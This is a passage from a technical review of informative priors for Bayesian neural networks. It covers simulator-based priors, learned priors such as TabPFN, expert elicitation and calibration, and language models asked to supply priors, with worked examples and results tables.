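A single-output example shows why the discrepancy term matters. Suppose the simulator gives 6 ± 0.1 over all plausible constants, the true value is 7, and ten measurements with noise of standard deviation 1 average 7. Without a discrepancy term, the posterior is 6.09 ± 0.10, and the true value lies far outside that interval. Adding a discrepancy term with standard deviation 1 changes the posterior to 6.91 ± 0.30. The term also keeps the prior from violating Cromwell's rule. A simulator with four unknown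 constants can produce only a four-parameter family of functions, so without the added Gaussian process every other function would have zero probability.

Treven and colleagues tested SIMPEL on four simulated systems: a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, the climate in a greenhouse and a race car. For each, a simple simulator supplied the prior and a more detailed one stood in for the real system. SIMPEL had a low NLL with few training examples and matched the best alternatives with many. The alternatives included networks with general-purpose priors, the simple simulator with fitted constants, and a "grey-box" method that fits the simulator first and then trains a Bayesian network to correct it. In a one-dimensional example with two observations, the grey-box method predicted the mean well but gave much wider intervals than SIMPEL because it used the simulator only for the mean.

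They also removed the discrepancy term and used the simulator alone as the prior. This did as well as the full method for gene expression, the greenhouse and the race car, where varying the constants apparently gave enough flexibility. On the pendulum, it fell behind as the amount of data grew, which is what one would expect from a prior that excludes the truth. The omission did little harm when there was little data, so a small pilot study might not reveal the problem.

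The most practical test used a radio-controlled model car learning to park in reverse with a fast, drifting manoeuvre. The prior came from a bicycle model, which describes steering but not tyre behaviour. In each episode, the car drove for 100 steps, the networks learned from the new data, and a control program was trained on the learned model. With SIMPEL, the car needed about half as many episodes as with networks without a simulator prior. It drove towards the target from the first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth, when the car without the simulator prior was still driving away from the target.

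The parking result shows that even a crude simulator can reduce the number of expensive experiments needed. It is less informative about uncertainty, because a better average prediction of how the car responds to steering could produce the same saving. The simulated tests also somewhat favor the method, because a more elaborate version of the prior's simulator stood in for reality. The Gaussian fit in step 4 can represent only one group of likely functions. In an example with two distinct groups, it found only one, although Treven and colleagues describe a slower alternative that finds both.

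### Which studies measured uncertainty

Only one further study reports expected calibration error (ECE). *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks using a Dirichlet process* (Raj, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses prior knowledge about how difficult a classification task is. The user specifies how the predicted probabilities should be distributed over a whole dataset, with most near 0 or 1 if the task is easy and many in between if it is ambiguous. During training, the method compares this distribution with a histogram of the network's current predictions and penalises differences. The user can also state how common each class is.

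| Task | ECE, standard prior | ECE, with task knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| Digits 3 and 5, convolutional network, 8,000 images | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Digits 3 and 5, convolutional network, 1,000 images | 0.024 | 0.041 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the reviews and photographs, and NLL improved on both, so the lower ECE there reflects better confidence levels. But the same method made calibration worse on the smallest digit dataset, and it did not help the network tell photographs from images of house numbers. The gains also come partly from tuning, since Raj and colleagues used validation data to choose between two candidate distributions and set the strength of the penalty. All the networks used mean-field inference, so the added knowledge may have compensated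 for errors in the approximation as well as for a poor prior.

The other studies measured the following:

| Study | Knowledge | Accuracy or error | Rule-following | NLL | ECE or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Relevant inputs, variance explained | yes | no | no | no |
| Yang and colleagues | Allowed outputs | yes | yes | no | not in the main text |
| Nisonoff and colleagues | Predicted values | yes | no | yes | no |
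| Sam and colleagues | Rules as penalties | yes | yes | no | no |
| Treven and colleagues | Simulator | yes | no | yes | no |

Neither accuracy nor rule-following measures calibration. In the alloy example, a slightly wrong prior improved accuracy but made the intervals overconfident, and a network can follow a wrong rule as closely as a right one. NLL is more informative, but it can improve substantially through accuracy alone, as the binding data show.

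The evidence that these methods improve uncertainty estimates is much weaker than the evidence that they improve predictions from little data. Some of the missing coverage tests would be easy to run. Nisonoff and colleagues had measured values for nearly 49,000 fluorescent proteins outside their training set, enough to calculate coverage separately for each number of mutations. Treven and colleagues could have generated any number of test cases from their detailed simulators. Coverage is harder to test for the clinical rules, because the test would need outcomes for the patients the rules apply to, and there are few records for those patients.

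## Experiments with priors learned from other data

Data from related problems can supply a prior without anyone having to encode expert knowledge as rules or a simulator. Suppose the engineer has no expert to ask but knows the strengths of 50 similar alloys, which average 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation is a natural prior for a new alloy. If the new alloy is a typical member of the group, the prior has roughly the right centre and width, and its 95% intervals will have about the right coverage on average.

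Doing the same for a network is harder, because nobody can look up the true weights for past tasks. Researchers have found three ways to learn a prior without them. Pretraining uses the posterior from one large task as the prior for another task. Meta-learning fits a prior to many datasets at once. Prior-fitted networks learn to make Bayesian predictions from millions of artificial datasets, and the program that generates those datasets acts as the prior.

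### Pretraining: a posterior becomes a prior

In ordinary transfer learning, a network trains on a large source task, such as ImageNet, and the trained weights become the starting point for a smaller target task. A starting point is not a prior, however. If training on the target task always reached the lowest loss, the result would not depend on where it started. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, instead built what the source task had taught the network into the prior:

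1. Continue training the pretrained network for a short time and record its weights along the way. Their average $\bar w$ and covariance $\Sigma$ define a Gaussian approximation to the source posterior.
2. Multiply the covariance by a number $\lambda \ge 1$, which gives the prior $\mathcal{N}(\bar w, \lambda\Sigma)$.
3. Replace the last layer, since the target task has different classes, and give its weights an ordinary zero-mean Gaussian prior.
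4. Sample from the posterior for the target data with a stochastic-gradient method.

The scale $\lambda$ matters because a large source dataset produces a very narrow posterior. Suppose 10,000 measurements of one alloy put its strength at 9 ± 0.02. If that posterior were the prior for a different alloy, it would count as 10,000 measurements, and four new measurements averaging 10 would leave the estimate at 9.00. With $\lambda = 2{,}500$, the prior standard deviation becomes 1, the prior counts as four measurements, and the estimate moves to 9.5. Reusing the posterior unchanged would be correct only if both alloys had the same strength.

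Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out images from the target task. On CIFAR-10, a badly chosen scale could ruin accuracy. Values too small did much more harm than values too large, as in the alloy example.

A simpler and now common choice is to centre the prior on the pretrained weights and give every weight the same variance. In training, this amounts to weight decay towards the pretrained weights instead of zero. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the learned covariance consistently did better than equal variances on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Performance improved as the covariance captured more directions in weight space, then levelled off, so a fairly small number of directions contained most of the useful information.

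The learned prior also improved the uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian averaging with the learned prior gave the best NLL and, in plots of accuracy against confidence, the best calibration of the methods compared. Ordinary transfer learning was more accurate than a Bayesian network with a zero-mean prior but had a worse NLL, which means its confidence levels were poor. An ensemble of transferred networks did not solve this. Its members all started from the same weights and made similar predictions, and the ensemble did clearly worse than an average over ten posterior samples.

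The gains were largest for target datasets of intermediate size. They were small when the task was to label every pixel of street scenes, which is a different kind of task from the pretraining one. Predicted and true regions overlapped by 75.5% with a zero-mean prior and 76.5% with the best learned prior.

### Meta-learning: one prior for many datasets

A single source task shows which weights worked once. A collection of related datasets also shows how much the right function varies from one task to the next, so the width of the prior no longer has to come from trial and error. Let the prior $p(w \mid \psi)$ be a Gaussian whose means and covariances are the adjustable numbers $\psi$. Each dataset $D_j$ has its own weights, but all datasets share $\psi$, and the ideal choice maximises

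$$\sum_j \log \int p(D_j \mid w)\,p(w \mid \psi)\,dw$$

This is the total log evidence, so the best prior is the one under which the observed datasets are most probable. Computing the evidence requires averaging over all possible weights for every dataset each time $\psi$ changes.

Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, avoid running a new inference procedure for each dataset. They train small auxiliary networks that propose an approximate posterior for any dataset in one pass:

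1. For each layer, an auxiliary network converts every observation into an artificial target for that layer's units, together with a noise level.
2. Given the weights of the earlier layers, finding the weights of this layer is then a linear regression, for which Bayes' rule has an exact solution.
3. The method draws the layer's weights from that solution, computes the layer's outputs and moves on to the next layer.
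4. Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the prior together. The objective rewards good predictions for held-out points in each dataset, and a good variational approximation to the posterior.

Rochussen and Fortuin first asked whether Gaussian weight priors can represent interesting functions. They learned priors from collections of sawtooth functions, step functions and artificial heartbeat recordings, and judged the results by eye. Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the originals. Also judged by eye, a version with an attention mechanism, which lets data points influence one another's processing, learned a prior that generated many recognisable handwritten digits.

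A Gaussian prior can produce steps even with one hidden unit. The function $\tanh(ux + a)$ with $u$ close to 50 jumps from $-1$ to $1$ around $x = -a/u$. If $a$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 25, the position of the jump varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, while its shape stays the same. This requires a prior with a large mean for $u$ and an output weight close to a fixed value. The standard prior allows neither because it centres every weight on zero.

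The learned priors keep the Gaussian shape but change the means and correlations of individual weights. This helps to explain why Cheng and colleagues, whose priors treated all weights alike, saw so little difference between prior families.

Next, Rochussen and Fortuin tested whether a good prior makes the choice of inference method unimportant. They compared six methods, including mean-field variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and their own, under the standard prior and under a learned one. They used four settings, each with 16 test datasets. Three settings used artificial functions: steps, sawtooths and draws from a Gaussian process. In the fourth, the network predicted rainfall over central Europe from longitude, latitude and temperature. They withheld all observations from Switzerland, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior.

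The learned prior almost always improved both the absolute error and the log predictive density (the NLL with the sign reversed). In the rainfall example, uncertainty rose over Switzerland, as it should. But the inference methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, so a good prior did not compensate for poor inference.

Rochussen and Fortuin did not report coverage, so the improvement in log predictive density could come partly from better average predictions. They also fitted the prior together with their own inference method, which may give that method an advantage over the other five.

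### When there are few datasets

A flexible prior can overfit the datasets it learns from, just as a network can overfit individual observations. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this on two small collections of datasets. In the first, the network predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from measurements of each animal. The prior came from only two datasets, one for males and one for females, and the test used infants. In the second, the network predicted how specialised each blood cell was from the activity of 3,451 genes, reduced to 100 summary features. The prior came from ten groups of cells, and the test used an eleventh.

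The method can be set to learn only part of the prior, starting with the earliest layers, and keep the standard Gaussian for the rest. Results were best with 80% of the prior learned for the abalone data and 50% for the cell data. A fully learned prior clearly overfitted the abalone data. These percentages are not general recommendations, since each collection had a single test dataset and the results average only four runs.

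The engineer would have the same problem. With precisely known strengths for only two earlier alloys, the estimated standard deviation across alloys is less than half the true one 38% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time with ten alloys. A prior learned from too few related datasets is therefore often far too narrow. Keeping part of the prior fixed and wide is a crude but sensible protection against this.

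### Prior-fitted networks

Meta-learning needs a supply of related datasets, and a computer program can generate as many as anyone wants. This is how developers train prior-fitted networks, of which the best known is TabPFN, a family of models for tables of data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Write a program that draws a random data-generating process and produces a dataset from it. This program is the prior.
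2. Split each dataset into labelled examples and queries.
3. Train one large network to predict the answers to the queries, with the labelled examples as part of its input.
4. After millions of artificial datasets, fix the network's weights. To use it, supply a real dataset as the labelled examples and ask for predictions.

The network never computes a posterior, yet its predictions approximate Bayesian ones. Let $q$ be the network's predictive distribution and $p$ the exact one under the prior. The average training loss is

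$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(y \mid x, D)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so minimising the loss pushes the network towards the exact answer. For example, suppose the program draws a strength from a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, then generates five measurements with noise of standard deviation 2. A network that learns to predict the fifth measurement from the first four should end up with the prediction that Bayes' rule gives, which is a Gaussian whose mean is halfway between 6 and the average of the four, and whose variance is 4.5.

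TabPFN's program mixes several kinds of process, including structural causal models, in which each variable depends on a few others plus noise, and Bayesian neural networks with random weights. TabICL, a competing model, adds processes based on decision trees. TabPFN's own weights are fixed, so it is not a Bayesian neural network in the usual sense, but its prior is partly made of such networks.

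People design this prior and no algorithm fits it to data, but experience with real data shapes it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, explains that the developers adjusted the program to generate more tables with many columns, categories with many values, and test rows from a different group than the training rows. Earlier versions had been weak on such data.

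### Accuracy and calibration of the latest models

TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, ranks first on TabArena, a widely used benchmark of 51 datasets, and on ScoringBench, which scores whole predictive distributions on 101 regression datasets. On ScoringBench, it beat its predecessor (*TabPFN-3*, 2026) on 85 datasets, although the median improvement was only 1.3%. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks remain ahead on very large tables and on time-ordered or grouped data, although according to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on time-ordered and grouped data with up to 100,000 rows.

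Independent tests of calibration are also mostly favourable. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models for tabular data with conventional methods on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets, each with at most 5,000 training rows. The table shows medians across datasets. The coverage error is the sum of two gaps between actual coverage and the 90% target. The first gap is measured on all test cases, and the second only on those within the range of a single input where coverage looked worst on separate data.

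| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Variance explained | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 90.2% | 0.018 | 88% | 0.056 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 89.9% | 0.024 | 87% | 0.055 |
| TabDPT 1.3, trained on real tables | 90.1% | 0.018 | 89% | 0.058 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 88.0% | 0.045 | 85% | 0.098 |
| Tuned neural network | 88.6% | 0.031 | 85% | 0.113 |
| Tuned boosted trees | 88.3% | 0.029 | 74% | 0.237 |

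The pretrained models are better on every measure and achieve good coverage with narrow intervals. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the tuned networks and boosted trees needed part of their training data for validation. Artificial and real training tables seem to work about equally well. TabPFN-3.5 is better calibrated than TabPFN v2 for classification, but its coverage for regression is no better. Zhao and colleagues found that, in regression generally, accurate predictions did not reliably indicate good calibration.

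The advantage may extend beyond tabular data. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports that replacing the last layer of a fine-tuned network with TabPFN substantially reduced its calibration error without further training.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks, because real data show whether an event happened but not how probable it was. Ebrahim fixed the analysis in advance and compared three pretrained models with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. TabPFN-3.5 came as close to the true risks as the regression did in 44 of 48 main scenarios and closer in the other four. Those four scenarios each had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events, so there was very little data to outweigh a prior.

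"Equally close" is a broad category here, because even a perfect model counted as no better than logistic regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. In 1,000 other randomly chosen designs, the pretrained models had clearly lower calibration error than logistic regression in 25% to 38% of cases and clearly higher error in none. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, logistic regression's predicted risks were too extreme, while TabPFN-3.5's tended to be too moderate.

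Neither approach was reliable in absolute terms. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, at most half of the simulated studies gave well-calibrated risks under Ebrahim's criteria with either logistic regression or TabPFN-3.5. With TabICLv2, the latest TabICL model, only 1% to 3% did. Its developers divide its logits by a temperature of 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme, and its average predicted risk was about 0.6 percentage points below the true 3%. This error underestimates the average risk by a fifth but adds less than 0.01 to the ECE. On the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, TabICLv2's median ECE of 0.021 was almost as good as TabPFN-3.5's.

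### Learned priors against chosen kernels

A Gaussian process makes its assumptions explicit in a kernel, so comparing it with TabPFN shows the advantages and disadvantages of a broad learned prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN v2.5, an earlier version, and Gaussian processes with default settings. The interval score below is the average width of the 95% intervals plus 40 times the distance by which an interval misses. Error and score are relative to the standard deviation of the output, and lower is better for both. The first three problems are standard test formulas with little noise, and the last two use real data.

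| Problem | Observations | Error, Gaussian process | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, Gaussian process | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Elevators, 18 inputs | 720 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn, 32 inputs | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

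The default kernel suits the Griewank function so well that the Gaussian process is almost exact after 100 observations. TabPFN's prior covers a huge variety of functions and gives little probability to any particular kind, so TabPFN needs more data to find the right one. On the Rosenbrock function, the default kernel fits badly and TabPFN does much better. Changing the kernel greatly improved the Gaussian process there, but a user has to notice the poor fit first.

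On the buckling data, the Gaussian process had less than half of TabPFN's error, but its intervals were far too narrow, with an average width of 0.04 and a penalty for misses of 1.52. TabPFN's intervals averaged 0.66 in width and almost never missed badly. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user needs the best single estimate or needs to know how wrong it could be. Unlike a Gaussian process, TabPFN does not divide its uncertainty into noise and epistemic uncertainty, so its users cannot easily tell whether more data would help.

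### Are the related data representative?

Rochussen and Fortuin argue that Bayesians should use today's abundant data to learn powerful priors, instead of "squeezing posteriors out of dubious priors". The results support this argument where related data are plentiful, since priors learned from data have beaten the standard Gaussian prior in nearly every direct comparison.

However, how well a learned prior works depends on how closely the old tasks resemble the new one. If the engineer's 50 alloys are all steels and the new one is titanium, their average and spread may be precise but irrelevant. The prior will look well founded because it rests on data, but it can be as wrong as the expert's guess of 6 ± 1. Priors learned from artificial data have the same problem. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that a prior-fitted network is calibrated only for tasks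 that its prior captures adequately, and that lenders' data may differ systematically from the artificial tables.

Widening the prior, as in pretraining, reduces the danger but gives up some of the benefit. Another approach lets users choose what counts as related. The model in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) takes auxiliary datasets as part of its input and treats them as a description of the prior. The engineer could then replace the steel data with titanium alloy data without training a new network. The engineer would still use expert knowledge to judge which alloys are similar, but experts may find it easier to provide their knowledge in this form.

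### Using the same data twice

Estimating a prior from data, known as empirical Bayes, causes little trouble when the data come from other tasks. If they come from the target task, the same observations influence the posterior twice, through the prior and through the likelihood.

In the extreme case, the engineer takes the posterior from four measurements, say 10 ± 1, as a prior and then updates it on the same four measurements. The estimate stays at 10, but the standard deviation falls to 0.71, as if there had been eight measurements. The 95% interval then contains the true value only 83% of the time.

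Usually people estimate only a few settings of the prior, such as its width. Suppose the engineer fixes the prior mean at 6 and chooses the prior variance $\tau^2$ that maximises the evidence. With a standard error of 1, the solution is

$$\tau^2 = \max\big\{0,\ (\bar y - 6)^2 - 1\big\}$$

If the measurements average 10, this gives a standard deviation of 3.9, so the prior widens when its mean conflicts with the data. When the true strength is 10, coverage is about 90%, compared with 11% for the fixed standard deviation of 1. But if the measurements average between 5 and 7, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 6. When the true strength is 7, this happens almost half the time, and coverage is only about 45%, compared with 96% for the fixed prior.

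The example is extreme because the width is estimated from a single average. In a network, one variance may apply to thousands of weights, and the data usually determine it better. A fully Bayesian treatment gives the width its own prior and averages over its possible values, as Tran and colleagues did when they inferred a variance for each layer. The risk grows with the number of prior settings being fitted. A prior with a separate mean and variance for every weight, fitted to the target data alone, could reproduce the training data with almost no uncertainty.

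Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that any informative prior rests on earlier data, and that learning a prior is legitimate if the target task's likelihood does not use exactly the same labelled data. Their procedure departs slightly from this rule, because they chose settings on held-out target images and then retrained on all the target images. With a handful of settings and thousands of images, the effect is probably negligible, but with 20 images it might not be.

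A prior-fitted network normally uses each of the user's observations only once, as part of its input. Data can still be used twice during development, when designers revise the artificial data after seeing benchmark results. The leading models rank differently on TabArena and on the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, who suggest overfitting to particular benchmarks as one possible reason. Their benchmark started from TabArena's 51 datasets, so it is not a completely fresh test either.

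## Studies of experts and language models as sources of priors

A learned prior depends on someone's judgement about which earlier datasets resemble the new problem, and kernels, rules and simulators depend on judgement even more. Psychologists and risk analysts have tested such judgements for decades by asking experts about quantities with known true values. More recently, researchers have asked large language models similar questions.

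### Turning an opinion into a distribution

Prior elicitation is the process of converting what an expert knows into a probability distribution. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, describe it as usually a task for two people: an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who handles the statistics. For the alloy, it might go like this:

1. The analyst asks for the lowest and highest plausible strength, a best estimate, and the probability that the truth lies in this range. The expert answers 4, 8, 6 and 80%.
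2. The analyst fits a distribution. A Gaussian has 80% of its probability within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the prior is 6 ± 1.56.
3. The analyst shows the expert what this prior implies. Single measurements have noise with standard deviation 2, so about 6% of them should be below 2.
4. The expert revises the answers. If hundreds of measurements on similar alloys were never below 2, either the range was too wide or the assumed noise is too large.

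Step 1 uses the question format that Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues used with defence experts in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*. Other analysts ask for percentiles directly, such as the value the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

These questions work because an alloy's strength has a meaning outside the model. Many statistical parameters have no such meaning, as Mikkola and colleagues point out, and network weights are an extreme example. An expert can say how strong the alloy should be at 20 and at 500 degrees, or how much two batches are likely to differ, and can check those answers against experience. The answers stay valid if the analyst adds a layer to the network.

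Step 2 is then the hard part, because the analyst has to find a prior on the parameters whose simulated outputs match the answers. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, represent the prior with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density can still be computed. This prior can have almost any shape and can let parameters depend on each other. They tested the method in four simulation studies, which do not show how well it works with real experts.

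Elicitation was still rare in practice in 2021. Mikkola and colleagues blamed a lack of methods that work for any model, of software that fits into analysts' usual tools, and of convincing success stories.

### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked students at a university in San Diego and information technology professionals about both the university and the technology industry. Experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts were about as overconfident as novices, although both groups expected experts to do much better.

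Hemming and colleagues worked with the Australian Department of Defence, which needed to predict losses of an aircraft that its forces had never flown. The experts answered the 17 questions of interest and 15 calibration questions whose true values were available. The average expert's 90% intervals contained the true value 36% of the time, even though the researchers chose a question format that tends to reduce overconfidence.

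*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 studies in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a test, at the 5% level, of whether their percentiles were consistent with the true values. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) shows that in the 6,761 forecasts from these studies, the true values are concentrated in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions.

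People's 50% ranges are also too narrow. In a 1969 report by Alpert and Raiffa, which *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes, twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside. But Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined about 5,000 expert intervals and found that the amount of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions.

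### A narrow interval becomes a narrow prior

An analyst who takes a 90% interval at face value divides its half-width by 1.645 to get the prior standard deviation. If such intervals contain the truth only half the time and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the half-width is really just 0.674 standard deviations. The correct standard deviation is then $1.645/0.674 = 2.44$ times the stated one. For a stated probability $c$ and an actual frequency $c'$, the factor is

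$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big((1+c)/2\big)}{\Phi^{-1}\big((1+c')/2\big)}$$

In the alloy example, this correction reduces the weight of a prior with standard deviation 1 from four measurements to two thirds of one.

The table shows average results over many such problems, each with four measurements and a stated prior standard deviation of 1. Without a prior, the mean squared error is 1.

| Experts' intervals | Correct prior sd | Coverage of 95% posterior interval, prior as stated | Squared error, prior as stated | Squared error, prior widened |
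|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time | 1.00 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% intervals that contain it 33% of the time | 1.57 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 90% intervals that contain it 50% of the time | 2.44 | 71% | 1.74 | 0.86 |
| 90% intervals that contain it 36% of the time | 3.52 | 55% | 3.34 | 0.93 |

Experts' typical 90% intervals make the estimate worse than using no expert if they are taken at face value, but improve it if they are widened first. Choosing how much to widen them requires only a record of how often similar intervals contained the true value, although a single widening factor will be too large for some experts and too small for others.

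### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, uses calibration questions to decide how much each expert should count. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, set out the procedure:

1. Each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question, including about ten calibration questions.
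2. The analyst finds the shares $s_i$ of true values in the four ranges between and beyond these percentiles. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares $p_i$ are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With $n$ questions, the mismatch is

$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large.

3. A second score, informativeness, rises as the expert's distributions become more concentrated.
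4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Analysts often exclude experts with an accuracy score below 5%.
5. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Suppose that, of ten true values, 0, 5, 4 and 1 fall in one expert's four ranges, and 2, 3, 2 and 3 fall in another's. Their accuracy scores are 0.68 and 0.014. Even if the second expert's distributions are twice as informative, the first gets 96% of the weight.

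Cooke and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights on questions not used to set them. The performance weights had a better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from sharper distributions, since their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Equal weighting alone therefore seems to remove much of the individual experts' overconfidence. These scores are weak evidence of good calibration, however, because the test often held back only two or three questions at a time. Rongen and colleagues tried five measures of accuracy on the same studies, and performance weights were also better calibrated on four of the five. In the defence study, equal weighting and a round of discussion improved calibration, and performance weights then made the forecasts more precise.

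Averaging experts' priors helps only if the analyst averages probabilities, not percentiles. Suppose one expert's prior for the alloy is 6 ± 1 and another's is 10 ± 1. Averaging the probabilities gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.24, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging the percentiles gives 8 ± 1, which is as narrow as either expert's prior but centered on a value that both consider unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call averaging percentiles a common and rather severe mistake.

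Some researchers doubt that selecting experts achieves much. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts differ less from one another than questions do. Similarly, in Nane and Cooke's study of ice sheets with 20 experts, the question explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within the experts' distributions, and the expert explained 2%.

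But experts differ by more than luck. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies. The two findings are compatible. Some experts are better than others, but no set of weights can correct the error if a question misleads the whole panel.

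### Asking language models for priors

Eliciting priors from language models takes much less effort than eliciting them from experts. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient of a linear model. They worded the request 100 ways and used the mixture of the 100 resulting Gaussians as the prior. On each of six datasets, one artificial and five clinical, the best of the three models gave a better prior than a standard Gaussian.

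One task was to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from home sensor data. With the elicited priors, the model reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study, because it needed fewer labelled cases. Doctors could also contribute knowledge in plain language. Adding to the prompt that patients with an infection wake more often at night moved the corresponding coefficient in the right direction.

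The standard Gaussian is a weak baseline, though. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (Zou and Liu, 2026) also compared elicited priors with zero-centred priors whose width is estimated from the data. On a diabetes dataset with 20 training observations, a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 gave 13% lower error than the standard Gaussian, but only 0.8% lower error than the best zero-centred prior.

Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to select 18 more regression problems and obtained priors from a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With 20 observations, the elicited prior means reduced the error by 2% to 7% on six problems compared with the best conventional prior, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on four. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, a mismatch that would also mislead a human expert.

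Few studies directly compare language models' priors with those of human experts. *Had enough of experts* (2024) compares priors from several language models with those of psychologists and neuroscientists. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts', and telling a model to play an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference. The models also disagreed with each other, as the experts did. The comparison does not establish which priors were closer to the truth.

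### Overconfidence in language models

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. By the formula above, the standard deviations were 3.4 to 17 times too small. Larger models did better, with coverage of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

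Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They used 30% of the questions to find how far the intervals had to stretch to contain about 95% of the true values, then applied the same stretch to the intervals for the remaining questions. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. Like Cooke's method, the correction needs questions with known answers that resemble the questions of interest.

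In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and stretching every interval by the same factor does not show which answers are more reliable. The models estimated 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Their priors were about as accurate as five real observations. Combining data with priors from one model, o4-mini, gave a better estimate than combining the same data with a flat prior in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of observations.

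Language models can also make priors too wide. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three models for a moderately and a weakly informative prior for predicting heart disease. All the moderately informative priors had the right signs, but many were too narrow. The researchers measured how far each prior was from the estimates based on the data alone:

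| Model | Average divergence, moderately informative | Average divergence, weakly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 |

ChatGPT's weak priors did badly because they were extremely wide. All three models expressed more confidence in their moderately informative priors, although the weak ones fitted better for Claude and Gemini. But a large divergence does not always mean a bad prior. The priors encoded a strong rise in heart disease risk with age, which is well established even though this dataset shows only a weak link.

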